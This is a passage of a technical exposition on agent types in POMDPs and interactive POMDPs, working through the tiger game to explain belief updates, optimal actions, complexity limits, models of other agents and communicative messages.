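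| Listen, then open right whatever the growl | 9 | −101 | 0.98 and 1 |

Because the value function is convex, free information never lowers an agent's expected reward. Information splits a belief into several possible later beliefs that average out to the original one, and on a convex curve the average of the values at the later beliefs is at least the value at the original belief. With one step left, an agent with belief 0.5 expects a reward of −1, while an agent that knows where the tiger is expects 10, so the first agent should be willing to give up as much as 11 to learn the tiger's location.

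The number of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. With three actions and two observations, there are 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and over 14 million four-step plans. Most of them are never the best at any belief, and algorithms discard those at each round. Only five two-step plans are worth keeping, so every three-step plan worth considering consists of a first action and one of those five plans for each growl. This leaves 75 candidates instead of 2,187. In larger problems, finding out which plans can be safely discarded itself takes a lot of computation.

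Over an infinite horizon, the value function is still convex, but it may have infinitely many pieces, in which case no finite list of plans describes it exactly. The tiger game's value function has only finitely many pieces.

### What "Bayesian-rational" assumes

Deriving $OPT(\theta)$ from a type requires assumptions about the agent that are not part of the type. The agent must update its belief by Bayes' rule, maximise expected value, and expect to keep doing both at later steps. It must also carry out the whole calculation, however long, without error or delay.

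An agent's belief and frame determine its optimal actions even if they are incorrect. Suppose an agent believes its hearing is 85% accurate when it is 65% accurate. If it has heard two growls from the left and has one decision remaining, it believes with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. Its only optimal action is then to open the right-hand door, and it expects a reward of 6.7. The true probability is 0.775, and the true expected reward is −14.7. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the reward function on beliefs, $\rho$, may look strange because the agent seems to be rewarded just for believing that it is in a good state. They reply that the agent builds its belief from a correct model, so its expected rewards are the true ones. In general, a type's belief may not come from a correct model, and $OPT(\theta)$ then contains the actions that are best from the agent's own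 point of view.

The choice to rank actions by expected value also affects which action is optimal. An agent might instead rank them by the average of each action's worst 10% of outcomes, which finance calls conditional value at risk (CVaR). At $p = 0.95$ with one step left, the worst tenth of outcomes from opening the right-hand door is half −100 and half 10, so its CVaR is −45. Listening has a CVaR of −1, so this agent listens where a Bayesian-rational one opens the door. The two agents have the same type, because the optimality criterion in the frame covers only how rewards add up over time, but the assumption of Bayesian rationality rules out the agent that uses CVaR.

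### Ties

$OPT(\theta)$ is a set because several actions can share the highest value. With one step left and $p$ exactly 0.9, the agent is indifferent between listening and opening the right-hand door. With two steps left, these actions tie at every $p$ above about 0.98. At such beliefs, even a growl from the right would leave the agent confident enough to open the right-hand door, so the growl cannot affect its decision and the order of the two actions makes no difference. At $p = 0.99$, for example, an agent that opens the right-hand door and then listens expects $8.9 - 1 = 7.9$, and an agent that listens and then opens the right-hand door expects $-1 + 8.9 = 7.9$.

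Kaelbling and colleagues describe listening as the only thing the agent does with two steps left. That policy is optimal, but at the extreme beliefs opening a door first is equally good, so an observer who took the policy for the complete answer would wrongly rule out opening. Any discounting breaks the tie. With $\gamma = 0.9$, opening first is worth 8.0 and listening first is worth 7.01.

When several actions are optimal, the agent may pick any one of them or choose among them at random. An agent acting alone expects the same reward whichever it picks. But the choice matters to anyone trying to predict the agent, and for that purpose Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assign every optimal action equal probability.

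### How hard it is to find the optimal actions

A type may determine its optimal actions even when there is no practical way to find them. Researchers could already plan in polynomial time for an agent that sees the state, but Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the problem is PSPACE-complete for an agent that sees the state only partially. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with problem size, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. Unless P equals PSPACE, which few researchers expect, no algorithm solves every finite-horizon POMDP in polynomial time.

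The difficulty of finding optimal actions depends on the frame. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, compare several restricted kinds of finite-horizon POMDP. If the agent receives no informative observations, or if the transitions and observations are deterministic, the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier than PSPACE-complete but still intractable in the worst case. Occasionally seeing the true state does not make the problem easier in general. Bovy and colleagues prove this for an agent that sees the true state with probability one half at each step. The proof starts from hard problems in which no reward is positive and the question is whether the agent can expect a total of exactly 0. There is always some chance that the agent never sees the state, and any mistake in that case pulls its expected total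 below 0, so it still has to solve the original problem.

For infinite horizons, the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance correctly, however long it runs. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that it is undecidable whether an agent has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold, for discounted, undiscounted and average rewards. This result applies directly to $OPT(\theta)$. Suppose an agent can either accept a fixed payment or play a POMDP with discounting. Accepting the payment is optimal exactly when no policy for the POMDP is worth more, so a general method for finding the members of $OPT(\theta)$ would also solve the undecidable threshold problem.

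With discounting, the problem arises only when the payment exactly equals the value of the game. If the two differ, enough rounds of value iteration will show which is larger, although the number of rounds may be enormous. If they are equal, value iteration never confirms it, and no other algorithm does so in every case. Replacing expected value with a more cautious measure doesn't remove the problem. According to *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026), it is undecidable whether an agent can achieve a discounted total with a CVaR above 0, even if the agent always receives the same observation.

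Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that these limits matter especially to anyone who models agents as POMDPs. To predict an agent's actions from its type, an observer has to solve the agent's planning problem, exactly or approximately.

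## Types in the presence of other agents

An observer solving another agent's planning problem may also be a player in the same game. Suppose two agents, $i$ and $j$, face the tiger's doors together, and the tiger may move whenever either agent opens one. Whether $i$ should listen again then depends on whether $j$ is about to open a door, which depends on what $j$ believes and wants. To choose well, $i$ needs a belief about both the tiger and $j$'s type, and this belief becomes part of $i$'s own type.

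### Interactive states

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call their model of this situation an interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. For agent $i$ in the company of one other agent $j$, it has six parts, $\langle IS_i, A, T_i, \Omega_i, O_i, R_i \rangle$:

- $IS_i = S \times M_j$, the set of *interactive states*. Each one pairs a physical state with a model of $j$.
- $A = A_i \times A_j$, the set of joint actions, one for each agent.
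- $T_i$, the transition function, which gives the probability of each new physical state after a joint action.
- $\Omega_i$, the observations $i$ can make.
- $O_i$, the observation function, which gives the probability of each of $i$'s observations after a joint action and the physical state it leads to.
- $R_i$, the reward function, which gives $i$'s reward for each interactive state and joint action.

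Agent $i$'s belief $b_i$ is now a probability distribution over interactive states. The agent's type is still a belief and a frame, $\theta_i = (b_i, \widehat{\theta}_i)$, but $T_i$, $O_i$ and $R_i$ take the actions of both agents as inputs.

A belief over pairs can express how the tiger's position is related to what $j$ believes, which separate beliefs about the tiger and about $j$ cannot. Suppose $i$ doesn't know where the tiger is but has just watched $j$ look behind a door. Then $i$ gives probability one half to "the tiger is on the left and $j$ is certain of it" and one half to "the tiger is on the right and $j$ is certain of it". If $i$ instead gave a quarter to each of the four combinations of tiger position and $j$'s conviction, it would be just as unsure about the tiger and about $j$'s opinion, but it would think $j$ as likely to be wrong as right.

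An interactive state contains a model of every other agent, so the number of combinations grows fast as agents are added. With two physical states, three other agents and ten candidate models of each, $i$'s belief has $2 \times 10^3 = 2{,}000$ entries. Sonu and colleagues, who model police facing more than a thousand protesters, assume that the models of different agents are independent given the physical state. This assumption reduces the belief in the example above to $2 + 3 \times 2 \times 10 = 62$ entries, but $i$ can no longer directly represent a suspicion that two of the others are working together.

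The reward function takes the whole interactive state as input, so an agent may care about another agent's state of mind. For example, a teacher may want a pupil to believe something true. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expect that rewards will usually depend only on the physical state.

### Intentional and subintentional models

In its general form, a model of $j$ consists of the observations $j$ has made so far, a rule that turns any history of observations into probabilities for $j$'s actions, and an observation function that describes what $j$ can observe in the environment.

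In an *intentional model*, the rule for $j$'s actions comes from solving $j$'s planning problem. The model consists of a type of $j$ and the assumption that $j$ is Bayesian-rational, and $j$'s current belief replaces its history. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of looking at others the intentional stance. In the simplest case, $j$'s belief covers only the physical state. In general it may also cover models of $i$, which contain beliefs about $j$. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit this nesting to a finite level for computation.

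A *subintentional model* predicts $j$'s actions without assuming that $j$ has beliefs or preferences. The crudest is the no-information model, which gives every action the same probability. If $j$ can listen or open one of two doors, each of these three actions has probability one third.

*Fictitious play* is a little more refined. Here $i$ assumes that $j$ draws its action each time from a fixed but unknown distribution, which $i$ estimates from what $j$ has done. If $i$ starts as though it had seen each action once, and then sees $j$ listen seven times in a row, it expects $j$ to listen with probability 0.8 and to open each door with probability 0.1. (Strictly, fictitious play is a whole collection of models, one for each possible distribution.)

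A *finite-state controller* is a small machine whose internal state changes with each observation and determines its action. Such a model can reproduce optimal behavior exactly. In the endless tiger game studied by Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is should open a door once it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. A controller with five internal states, one for each difference from two more growls on the left to two more on the right, does the same.

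The controller contains no payoffs, however. If the penalty for meeting the tiger fell from −100 to −10, $j$ would be better off opening a door after a single growl. An agent $i$ with an intentional model of $j$ can predict this by changing one number in $j$'s frame and solving the problem again. With the controller, someone has to work out the new behaviour by other means and rebuild the controller.

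### The two autonomy assumptions

In an ordinary POMDP an action can change any part of the state, and an observation can depend on any part of it. Since the states of an I-POMDP contain models of $j$, this would allow $i$ an action that sets $j$'s belief to whatever $i$ likes, or an observation that reveals $j$'s preferences. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi think that an agent open to such treatment would not be autonomous, and they rule it out with two assumptions:

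- *Model non-manipulability*: agents' actions do not directly change other agents' models.
- *Model non-observability*: agents cannot directly observe other agents' models.

Because of these assumptions, $T_i$ and $O_i$ depend only on physical states and actions. In the two-agent tiger game, which has two physical states and nine joint actions, $T_i$ is a table of $2 \times 9 \times 2 = 36$ numbers, even though $j$ could hold any of infinitely many beliefs.

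Agent $i$ can still influence what $j$ believes by changing something in the world that $j$ will notice and use to update its belief. This leaves room for deception, and *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent* (2020) studies how to deceive an opponent while keeping the non-manipulability assumption. Agent $i$ can also infer what $j$ believes from what $j$ does. If $i$ cannot see $j$'s actions, it may have to infer those too, from their effects on the world.

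### From $j$'s type to $i$'s optimal actions

The set $OPT(\theta_i)$ now depends on what $j$ will do, so $i$ has to start with $j$'s problem. For each intentional model $\theta_j$ that it considers possible, $i$ solves $j$'s planning problem and finds $OPT(\theta_j)$. It then spreads probability equally over that set:

$$\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j) = \begin{cases} 1/|OPT(\theta_j)| & \text{if } a_j \in OPT(\theta_j), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

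A subintentional model gives the probabilities of $j$'s actions directly. Next, $i$ averages its own reward over $j$'s possible actions, and then over the interactive states $(s, m_j)$. This gives the expected immediate reward of an action $a$:

$$\rho_i(b_i, a) = \sum_{(s, m_j)} b_i(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j \in A_j} \Pr(a_j \mid m_j)\, R_i(s, m_j, a, a_j).$$

From this point on, the calculation has the same form as for a single agent:

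$$OPT(\theta_i) = \arg\max_{a \in A_i} \Big\{ \rho_i(b_i, a) + \gamma \sum_{o \in \Omega_i} \Pr(o \mid a, b_i)\, U(b_i', \widehat{\theta}_i) \Big\}.$$

Here $b_i'$ is $i$'s belief after taking action $a$ and observing $o$. The value function $U$ now takes a type as its input, and the new belief has to allow for what $j$ may have observed. If $i$'s belief is a continuous density, integrals replace the sums over interactive states.

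Ann and Bob's matching game is a one-shot game with no physical uncertainty. Suppose Ann believes with probability 0.4 that Bob thinks she will probably play *u*, and with probability 0.6 that he considers *u* and *d* equally likely. If he expects *u*, his only optimal action is *l*. If he considers them equally likely, *l* and *r* are both optimal, and Ann gives each probability one half. She therefore expects *l* with probability $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, and her best response is *u*.

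The equal split is a convention, because Bob's type does not determine how he breaks ties. If Ann thought Bob always broke ties by playing *r*, she would expect *l* with probability only 0.4, and her best response would be *d*.

### The two-agent tiger game

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version of the tiger game, each agent has the same three actions and the same payoffs as before, and its payoff depends only on its own action and the tiger's position. When either agent opens a door, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door at the next step. A listening agent still hears growls with 85% accuracy, but it also hears whether the other agent's door creaks, with 90% accuracy:

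| What $j$ does | $i$ hears a creak on the left | $i$ hears a creak on the right | $i$ hears no creak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Opens the left door | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Opens the right door | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The growl is independent of the creak, so the probability of each of the six possible observations is the product of a growl probability and a creak probability. If $i$ opens a door itself, all six are equally likely, so it learns nothing from the observation.

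Although $j$'s actions never directly affect $i$'s payoffs, they can change which action is best for $i$. Suppose $i$ has two decisions left and believes with probability 0.95 that the tiger is on the left, while $j$ has one decision left and then leaves the game. If $i$ opens the right-hand door now and listens afterwards, its expected payoff is $4.5 - 1 = 3.5$, whatever $j$ does.

If $i$ is sure that $j$'s probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.8, it knows that $j$ will listen. The tiger will stay put, and listening first is worth 6.14 to $i$, as it is to an agent alone, so $i$ should listen. If $i$ is instead sure that $j$'s probability is 0.95, $j$ will open the right-hand door. The tiger's position will then be random again, and one new growl can make $i$ only 85% sure of it, which is not enough to open a door. Listening first would be worth −2, because $i$ would end up listening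 twice, so $i$ should open the door at once. The two cases differ only in $i$'s belief about $j$'s belief, since $i$'s frame, its belief about the tiger and the frame it ascribes to $j$ are the same in both.

Usually $i$ will not know $j$'s belief exactly. Suppose $i$ knows $j$'s frame, including that $j$ has one decision left, but has no idea what $j$ believes. It represents this ignorance by a uniform density over $p_j$, the probability $j$ gives to the tiger being on the left. For each value of $p_j$ from 0 to 1, $i$ solves $j$'s one-step problem, which has the same thresholds as for an agent alone: $j$ opens a door if $p_j$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9, and listens in between. The ties at 0.1 and 0.9 don't matter, because they have probability zero under a continuous density. The three intervals have lengths 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so $i$ gives a probability of 0.8 to $j$'s listening and 0.1 to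 its opening each door.

In the single-agent version, something unexplained opened each door with probability 0.1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi chose that noise to match these predicted probabilities, so that they could compare the two approaches fairly. With one decision left, both approaches give $i$ the same expected rewards.

The noise stays the same when $j$'s situation changes, whereas $i$'s prediction of $j$'s actions changes with it. Suppose $j$ has two decisions left and plays as if it were alone. Opening a door is then optimal only when $p_j$ is above about 0.98 or below about 0.02, and even there it ties with listening. The equal-probability rule halves the chance of opening, so $i$ expects $j$ to open each door with probability of about 0.01, a tenth of what the noise model assumes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that with two decisions left $i$ already expects a higher total reward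 from the I-POMDP than from the model with noise. They attribute the difference to the fact that $i$ tracks how many steps $j$ has left.

Uncertainty about $j$'s frame also changes the prediction. Suppose $i$ thinks it equally likely that $j$'s penalty for meeting the tiger is −100 or −20. With the smaller penalty and one decision left, $j$ opens a door if it is at least about 63% sure that the tiger is behind the other one, so under the uniform density it opens each door with probability 0.37. Averaging over the two frames, $i$ predicts that $j$ will open each door with probability 0.23 and listen with probability 0.53.

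### Types as ready-made behaviours

Much work on interacting with strangers uses "type" for something simpler than a belief plus a frame. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016) treats a type as a "blackbox" programme that takes the history of the interaction as input and returns a probability for each action. The planning agent starts with a list of such programmes and a prior probability for each. After each action by the other agent, it multiplies each programme's probability by the probability that programme gave to the action, then rescales the results to sum to one.

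Suppose the list contains a cautious programme that listens 90% of the time and a rash one that listens half the time, and each starts with probability one half. After $j$ listens three times, the weights are $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and $0.5^3 = 0.125$, so the probability that $j$ is cautious is 0.85. The planner then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term payoff under this mixture.

Albrecht and Stone (2017) write in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* that the list of candidate programmes may come from an expert, from earlier interactions or from an automatic analysis of the task. They consider speed the method's great advantage, since a few observations are often enough to identify the right programme or one close to it. Learning an unfamiliar agent's behaviour from scratch takes far more observations.

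Like an I-POMDP agent, the agent in Albrecht and colleagues' method averages over the others' types and actions, looks ahead, and breaks its own ties uniformly at random. But their players see both the state and one another's actions, while agents in an I-POMDP generally see neither. The word "type" also means different things in the two models. When $j$ hears a growl, it acquires a new type in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's sense, with a new belief and the same frame, but its blackbox type stays the same because the programme already covers every history that $j$ might go through.

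Zhu and Lin (2025) bring many planners of this kind into one framework in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*. They assume every opponent follows a fixed policy that depends only on the current state, which they admit is a strong assumption because such opponents neither remember nor learn. The opponents' unknown policies then become a hidden part of the state, so the planning problem is a POMDP.

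Their general planner looks ahead in three stages. For the first $n$ steps, it accounts for how its belief about the opponents will change. For the next $m$ steps, it holds that belief fixed, and then it estimates the remaining value with a heuristic. If $n$ is infinite, the planner solves the POMDP exactly. If $n$ is zero and $m$ is infinite, it acts as if it would never learn more about its opponents.

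Zhu and Lin tested 13 planners on a task in which up to 50 agents cross a grid to their goals without colliding. For each empty cell, the planner's list of types had one entry, an opponent that mostly takes the shortest path to that cell. The score was the average route length, with a heavy penalty for collisions.

On a 12-by-12 map with four agents, where lower scores are better, the best belief-based planner scored 8.26 against a mixture of mainly goal-directed opponents. A simple agent that avoided every move that might end in a collision, and walked around opponents that had long stood still, scored 8.44. Against opponents that sometimes chased the planner, the belief-based planner did worse than the simple agent, scoring 13.65 compared with 11.76. The planner's list of possible opponent behaviours contained only paths to fixed cells, so it did not include chasing.

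On the largest maps, the cautious agent also won against the goal-directed opponents, but there the other planners had too little computing time to look far ahead. An I-POMDP would not automatically have avoided the problem of the chasers, because $i$ can't come to believe in a frame to which it initially gave zero probability.

### What the ready-made behaviours lose

When a modeller leaves out $j$'s belief, $i$ can no longer predict behaviour that depends on what $j$ doesn't know. If $j$'s action depends only on the tiger's position, $j$ must either know where the tiger is or ignore the growls. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), also by Hoang and Low, keeps $j$'s preferences but solves $j$'s problem as if $j$ could see the state, which greatly reduces the computation. In the tiger game, $i$ would then expect $j$ to go straight to the prize without listening. Hoang and Low argue that this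 simplification works well when the agents' senses and actions are accurate, but hearing in the tiger game is only 85% accurate, which falls well short of that condition.

Agent $i$ also loses a source of information about the world if it models other agents with a list of fixed policies. When the car in front brakes, the driver behind can infer that there is something on the road, because the driver in front probably saw it and wants to avoid it. This inference requires both parts of a type, what the driver in front believes and what that driver wants. With fixed policies, $i$ learns from the braking only which policy the other driver follows.

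Programmes that take the whole history as input avoid the first difficulty because they can imitate an agent that learns. But somebody has to supply the right programme, and it is hard to list in advance all the ways a partner might adapt. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *NestRL*, using a cooking game where two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking. They argue that a fixed hidden type is enough for a partner who doesn't adapt, but that people change their approach in response to what the other player does.

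They therefore model the partner as a belief and a policy, with the policy replacing the frame. They first train a set of partners against fixed policies, so that the partners learn to adapt. They then train the agent against these partners, so it practises with others that respond to it. To avoid computing nested beliefs, the agent uses a neural network to summarise the interaction so far, without calculating an explicit belief about its partner's beliefs. In a study with 25 people, this agent completed the task more often than agents trained by other methods.

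It is less clear that beliefs and preferences are worth modelling if the aim is only to predict behaviour. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, had a language model write short programmes that might explain an agent's behaviour so far, and then weighed the programmes by Bayes' rule. Their method predicted the next actions of people moving blocks around a grid about as well as human observers did, and better than a method that inferred goals and beliefs. The test favoured programmes, though, because the researchers had asked participants to act out ten simple routines, such as patrolling the grid. People pursuing their own aims may be harder to model this way.

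The results from a simulated household are more telling, because the agents did open-ended chores and could see only part of their surroundings. Jha and colleagues' method again beat the one that inferred goals and beliefs. But accuracy fell significantly when they forced the programmes to be strict finite-state machines, and they suggest that methods that infer an agent's goals may suit such settings better.

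## How a type changes as agents act and observe

In the single-agent tiger game, each growl changes one probability in the agent's type. When $j$ is present, $i$ also has to revise what it thinks $j$ believes, without hearing the growls that $j$ hears. To do this, $i$ has to work out what $j$ probably did and heard, and what a Bayesian-rational agent would conclude from that.

### The interactive belief update

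Suppose $i$ has belief $b_i$, takes action $a_i$ and then observes $o_i$. Its new probability for the physical state $s'$ together with the type $\theta_j' = (b_j', \widehat{\theta}_j')$ is

$$b_i'(s', \theta_j') = \beta \sum_{(s, \theta_j):\, \widehat{\theta}_j = \widehat{\theta}_j'} b_i(s, \theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, T_i(s, a, s')\, O_i(s', a, o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s', a, o_j)\, \tau(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j'),$$

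where $a = (a_i, a_j)$ is the joint action. The factors are:

- $b_i(s, \theta_j)$, the probability $i$ gave to the old state and $j$'s old type.
- $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$, the probability that $j$ took action $a_j$, which $i$ finds by solving $j$'s planning problem.
- $T_i(s, a, s')$, the probability that the two actions led to the new physical state.
- $O_j(s', a, o_j)$, the probability that $j$ then observed $o_j$.
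- $\tau(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j')$, which is 1 if $j$'s own update turns $b_j$ into $b_j'$ after that action and observation, and 0 otherwise.
- $O_i(s', a, o_i)$, the probability of what $i$ itself observed.

The constant $\beta$ again makes the results add up to 1. If $j$'s model is subintentional, $j$ has no belief to revise, so $\tau$ only checks that $j$'s new history is the old one with $o_j$ added at the end.

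Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi split the calculation into two steps. In the prediction step, $i$ uses every factor except $O_i$ to predict how the world and $j$'s belief may have changed. In the correction step, $i$ weights each possibility by $O_i$ and rescales. The prediction step has to track $j$'s possible actions separately because $i$'s observation may contain clues about which one $j$ took, such as the creaks in the tiger game.

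The new belief depends only on the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. Agent $i$ can therefore discard its history, as it can in the single-agent case.

### Where the autonomy assumptions enter

Most of the derivation is Bayes' rule. The step that needs the autonomy assumptions concerns the probability of the new interactive state, given the old one and the joint action. This probability is a product of three terms:

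$$\Pr(s' \mid s, \theta_j, a) \times \Pr(\widehat{\theta}_j' \mid s', s, \theta_j, a) \times \Pr(b_j' \mid \widehat{\theta}_j', s', s, \theta_j, a).$$

The first term is the transition function $T_i$, and the second is the probability that $j$ ends up with a certain frame. Model non-manipulability keeps $j$'s frame fixed, so only the belief in $j$'s type changes, and the sum in the update formula runs only over old types with the same frame as the new one.

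The third term accounts for the change in $j$'s belief. Agent $i$ averages over the observations $j$ may have received, weighting each by its probability $O_j(s', a, o_j)$. This relies on model non-observability, without which the probabilities could also depend on $i$'s type.

Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, points out that the first assumption could be relaxed to let agents disable one another's sensors. If $i$ could deafen $j$ by slamming a door, the second term would give some probability to $j$'s hearing accuracy changing from 85% to 50%, and the sum would have to include types with either frame.

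Agent $i$ can learn about $j$'s frame, including its payoffs, even though the frame stays fixed. Suppose again that $i$ knows nothing about $j$'s belief and thinks $j$'s penalty is equally likely to be −100 or −20. With one decision left, $i$ expects $j$ to open each door with probability 0.1 if the penalty is −100 and 0.37 if it is −20. Now suppose $i$ listens and hears a creak on the right, which has probability 0.135 under the larger penalty and 0.36 under the smaller one. Agent $i$'s probability for the smaller penalty then rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

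### A worked example

In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example, agent $i$ does not know where the tiger is and is certain that $j$ does not know either. Agent $i$ therefore believes that the tiger is on the left with probability 0.5 and on the right with probability 0.5, and that in both cases $j$'s probability for "left" is 0.5. Agent $i$ then listens.

To predict what $j$ does, $i$ solves $j$'s problem at a belief of 0.5 and finds that $j$ is certain to listen, so the tiger does not move. Next, $i$ considers what $j$ may have heard. A growl from the left moves $j$'s belief to 0.85, and a growl from the right moves it to 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, $j$ hears it there with probability 0.85, so $i$ gives probability $0.5 \times 0.85 = 0.425$ to "tiger left, $j$'s belief at 0.85" and $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$ to "tiger left, $j$'s belief at 0.15". The probabilities with the tiger on the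 right are symmetric.

Then $i$ hears a growl from the left and no creak. If the tiger is on the left, that observation has probability $0.85 \times 0.9 = 0.765$, and if it is on the right, $0.15 \times 0.9 = 0.135$. Multiplying and rescaling gives the last column:

| Tiger | $j$'s probability for "left" | After prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
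| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

The two rows with the tiger on the left add up to 0.85, which is what a lone agent would believe after one growl. The silence made no difference, because $i$ was already sure that $j$ would listen.

The growl did change what $i$ thinks $j$ believes. Before hearing it, $i$ thought $j$ was equally likely to assign probability 0.85 or 0.15 to the tiger being on the left. Now $i$ gives probability 0.745 to $j$ holding the 0.85 belief, because a growl from the left makes it more likely that the tiger is there, and so more likely that $j$ heard it there too.

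Suppose both listen again and $i$ hears the same thing as before. If $j$ updates as an agent alone would, its belief is now about 0.97, 0.5 or 0.03, and $i$ gives these values probabilities of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. If $j$ has one decision left, $i$ should therefore expect it to open the right-hand door with probability 0.70. $i$ could not have learned this from $j$'s actions, because $j$ has only listened.

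Hearing no creak is informative when $i$ is unsure what $j$ will do. Suppose $i$ is 95% sure that the tiger is on the left but has no idea what $j$ believes, and $j$ has one decision left. Agent $i$ listens and hears a growl from the left. If there is no creak, $i$'s belief rises to 99%. If there is a creak on the right, it falls to 91%, even though the growl agreed with what $i$ already thought. The creak alone makes it 70% likely that $j$ opened a door. If $j$ did, the tiger's position is random again, and the growl is $i$'s only evidence of where it is.

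### What tracking $j$ is worth

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also compare the I-POMDP with the fixed-noise POMDP over three decisions, again for an agent $i$ that starts with no idea what $j$ believes. The I-POMDP agent has no advantage with one decision left, some with two, and more with three.

With two decisions left, the whole advantage comes from knowing that $j$ will become more willing to open a door as it has fewer steps left. With three left, $i$ also gains from tracking $j$'s belief.

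In the three-step case, after listening once and hearing a growl from the left and no creak, $i$ predicts that $j$, with two steps to go, will open the left door with probability 0.009, listen with probability 0.966 and open the right door with probability 0.025. The noise model still gives these actions probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Agent $i$ expects $j$ to listen because $j$ has time to gather more evidence. It thinks $j$ is more likely to open the right door than the left because $j$ has probably heard the tiger on the left as well.

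The published comparison plots what each agent expects to earn under its own model, which can differ from what it would actually earn. Suppose $i$ has two decisions left, is 95% sure that the tiger is on the left, and expects $j$ to open each door now with probability about 0.01. It then expects to earn about 5.9 by listening first. The agent with the noise model expects only 4.0 from listening, because it thinks the tiger is more likely to move. That is still more than the 3.5 it expects from opening the right-hand door at once, so both agents listen. Both then open the right-hand door if they hear another growl from the left, so they would earn the same.

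At 97%, however, the agent with the noise model opens the door immediately, for an expected value of 5.7, while the I-POMDP agent listens first, for about 6.4. If the I-POMDP agent is right about $j$, it is better off by 0.7.

Creaks can produce larger reversals. With three steps left, the I-POMDP agent opens a door at once only if it is more than 97.1% sure where the tiger is. Suppose it is 90% sure that the tiger is on the left, listens, and hears a creak along with a growl from the right. It concludes that $j$ has probably opened a door and reset the game. It also knows that $j$ learned nothing from opening the door, so $j$ will spend the next two steps listening. The growl from the right is therefore evidence about the tiger's new position, which will not change again. If a second growl comes from the right, the agent can open the left-hand door, even though it originally believed the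 tiger was there.

Even so, $i$ expects less than it would if it were alone with the doors, because $j$ sometimes does move the tiger.

### Adding messages

So far, $i$ learns about $j$ only from growls and creaks. *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions* (Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari, 2019) adds messages between agents. Sending a message is an action, and receiving one is an observation. At each step an agent chooses both a physical action and a message, so $OPT(\theta)$ becomes a set of action-message pairs. A message can be empty or state a probability distribution over something the speaker may have beliefs about, such as the tiger's position. The speaker need not believe the message, and sending it can lower the speaker's reward.

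Messages require two changes to the update formula. First, $\Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)$ becomes $\Pr(m, a_j \mid \theta_j)$, the probability that an agent of type $\theta_j$ would take that action and send the message $m$ that $i$ received. Second, $\tau$ takes the message $i$ sent as an additional input, because $j$ will take it into account when it updates. The transition function stays the same because messages do not change the tiger's location.

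The new probability measures how sincere $j$ is. Agent $i$ can find it by assuming that $j$ always sends messages that are optimal for $j$, or that it usually does. In the second case, the probability that $j$ chooses a message and action with value $U$ to $j$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$. If $\lambda$ is 0, $j$ chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows, $j$ comes closer to always choosing the best option.

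Gmytrasiewicz works through a cooperative tiger game in which hearing is only 60% accurate. If both agents open the door with the gold, each gets 20, but if they open different doors, each loses 100. Agent $i$ hears a growl from the left, which takes its belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.6. It listens again, hears another growl from the left, and receives a message from $j$ that the probability of the tiger being there is 0.6.

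With the message, $i$'s belief rises to 0.77 instead of 0.69. If $j$ is sincere, it must have heard a growl from the left, so $i$ treats the message as exactly as much evidence as one more growl. An agent that took the message at face value might instead move back towards 0.6. If the agents keep agreeing and exchanging beliefs, $i$ reaches 0.94 at step 5, while on its own it would need until step 8.

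Agent $i$ also avoids counting its own evidence twice. At the next step, $j$ reports 0.77, based on two growls $j$ heard and one that $i$ had told it about. By then $i$ has heard three growls, including the one it told $j$ about. Because $i$ has kept track of how $j$ reached 0.77, it counts five growls in total and its belief becomes 0.88. If it had treated the report as independent evidence, it would have counted six growls and its belief would have been 0.92.

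If $j$ may be lying, the message is also evidence about $j$'s frame. Suppose $i$ thinks there is a 20% chance that $j$ is an opponent who always reports the opposite of what it heard. After the same two growls and the same message, $i$'s belief is 0.74 instead of 0.77, and the probability it gives to $j$ being an opponent falls to 18%, because the message fits what $i$ heard. A message pointing to the right would have raised that probability to 23%. In Gmytrasiewicz's framework, such a rule for lying would have to follow from $j$'s payoffs, and he leaves a full treatment of deception to later work.

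### Whether messages respect autonomy

Messages are formally compatible with the assumptions that an agent can neither directly change nor directly observe another's type. Agent $i$'s words change $j$'s belief only through $j$'s own update, which may discount them, and $j$'s frame stays fixed. A message from $j$ does not reveal its type, since $j$ could have sent it while believing something else. But in 2005 Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi expected agents to affect one another's beliefs typically by changing the environment, whereas a message affects beliefs without changing the environment. Messages also always arrive, because the framework assumes perfect transmission.

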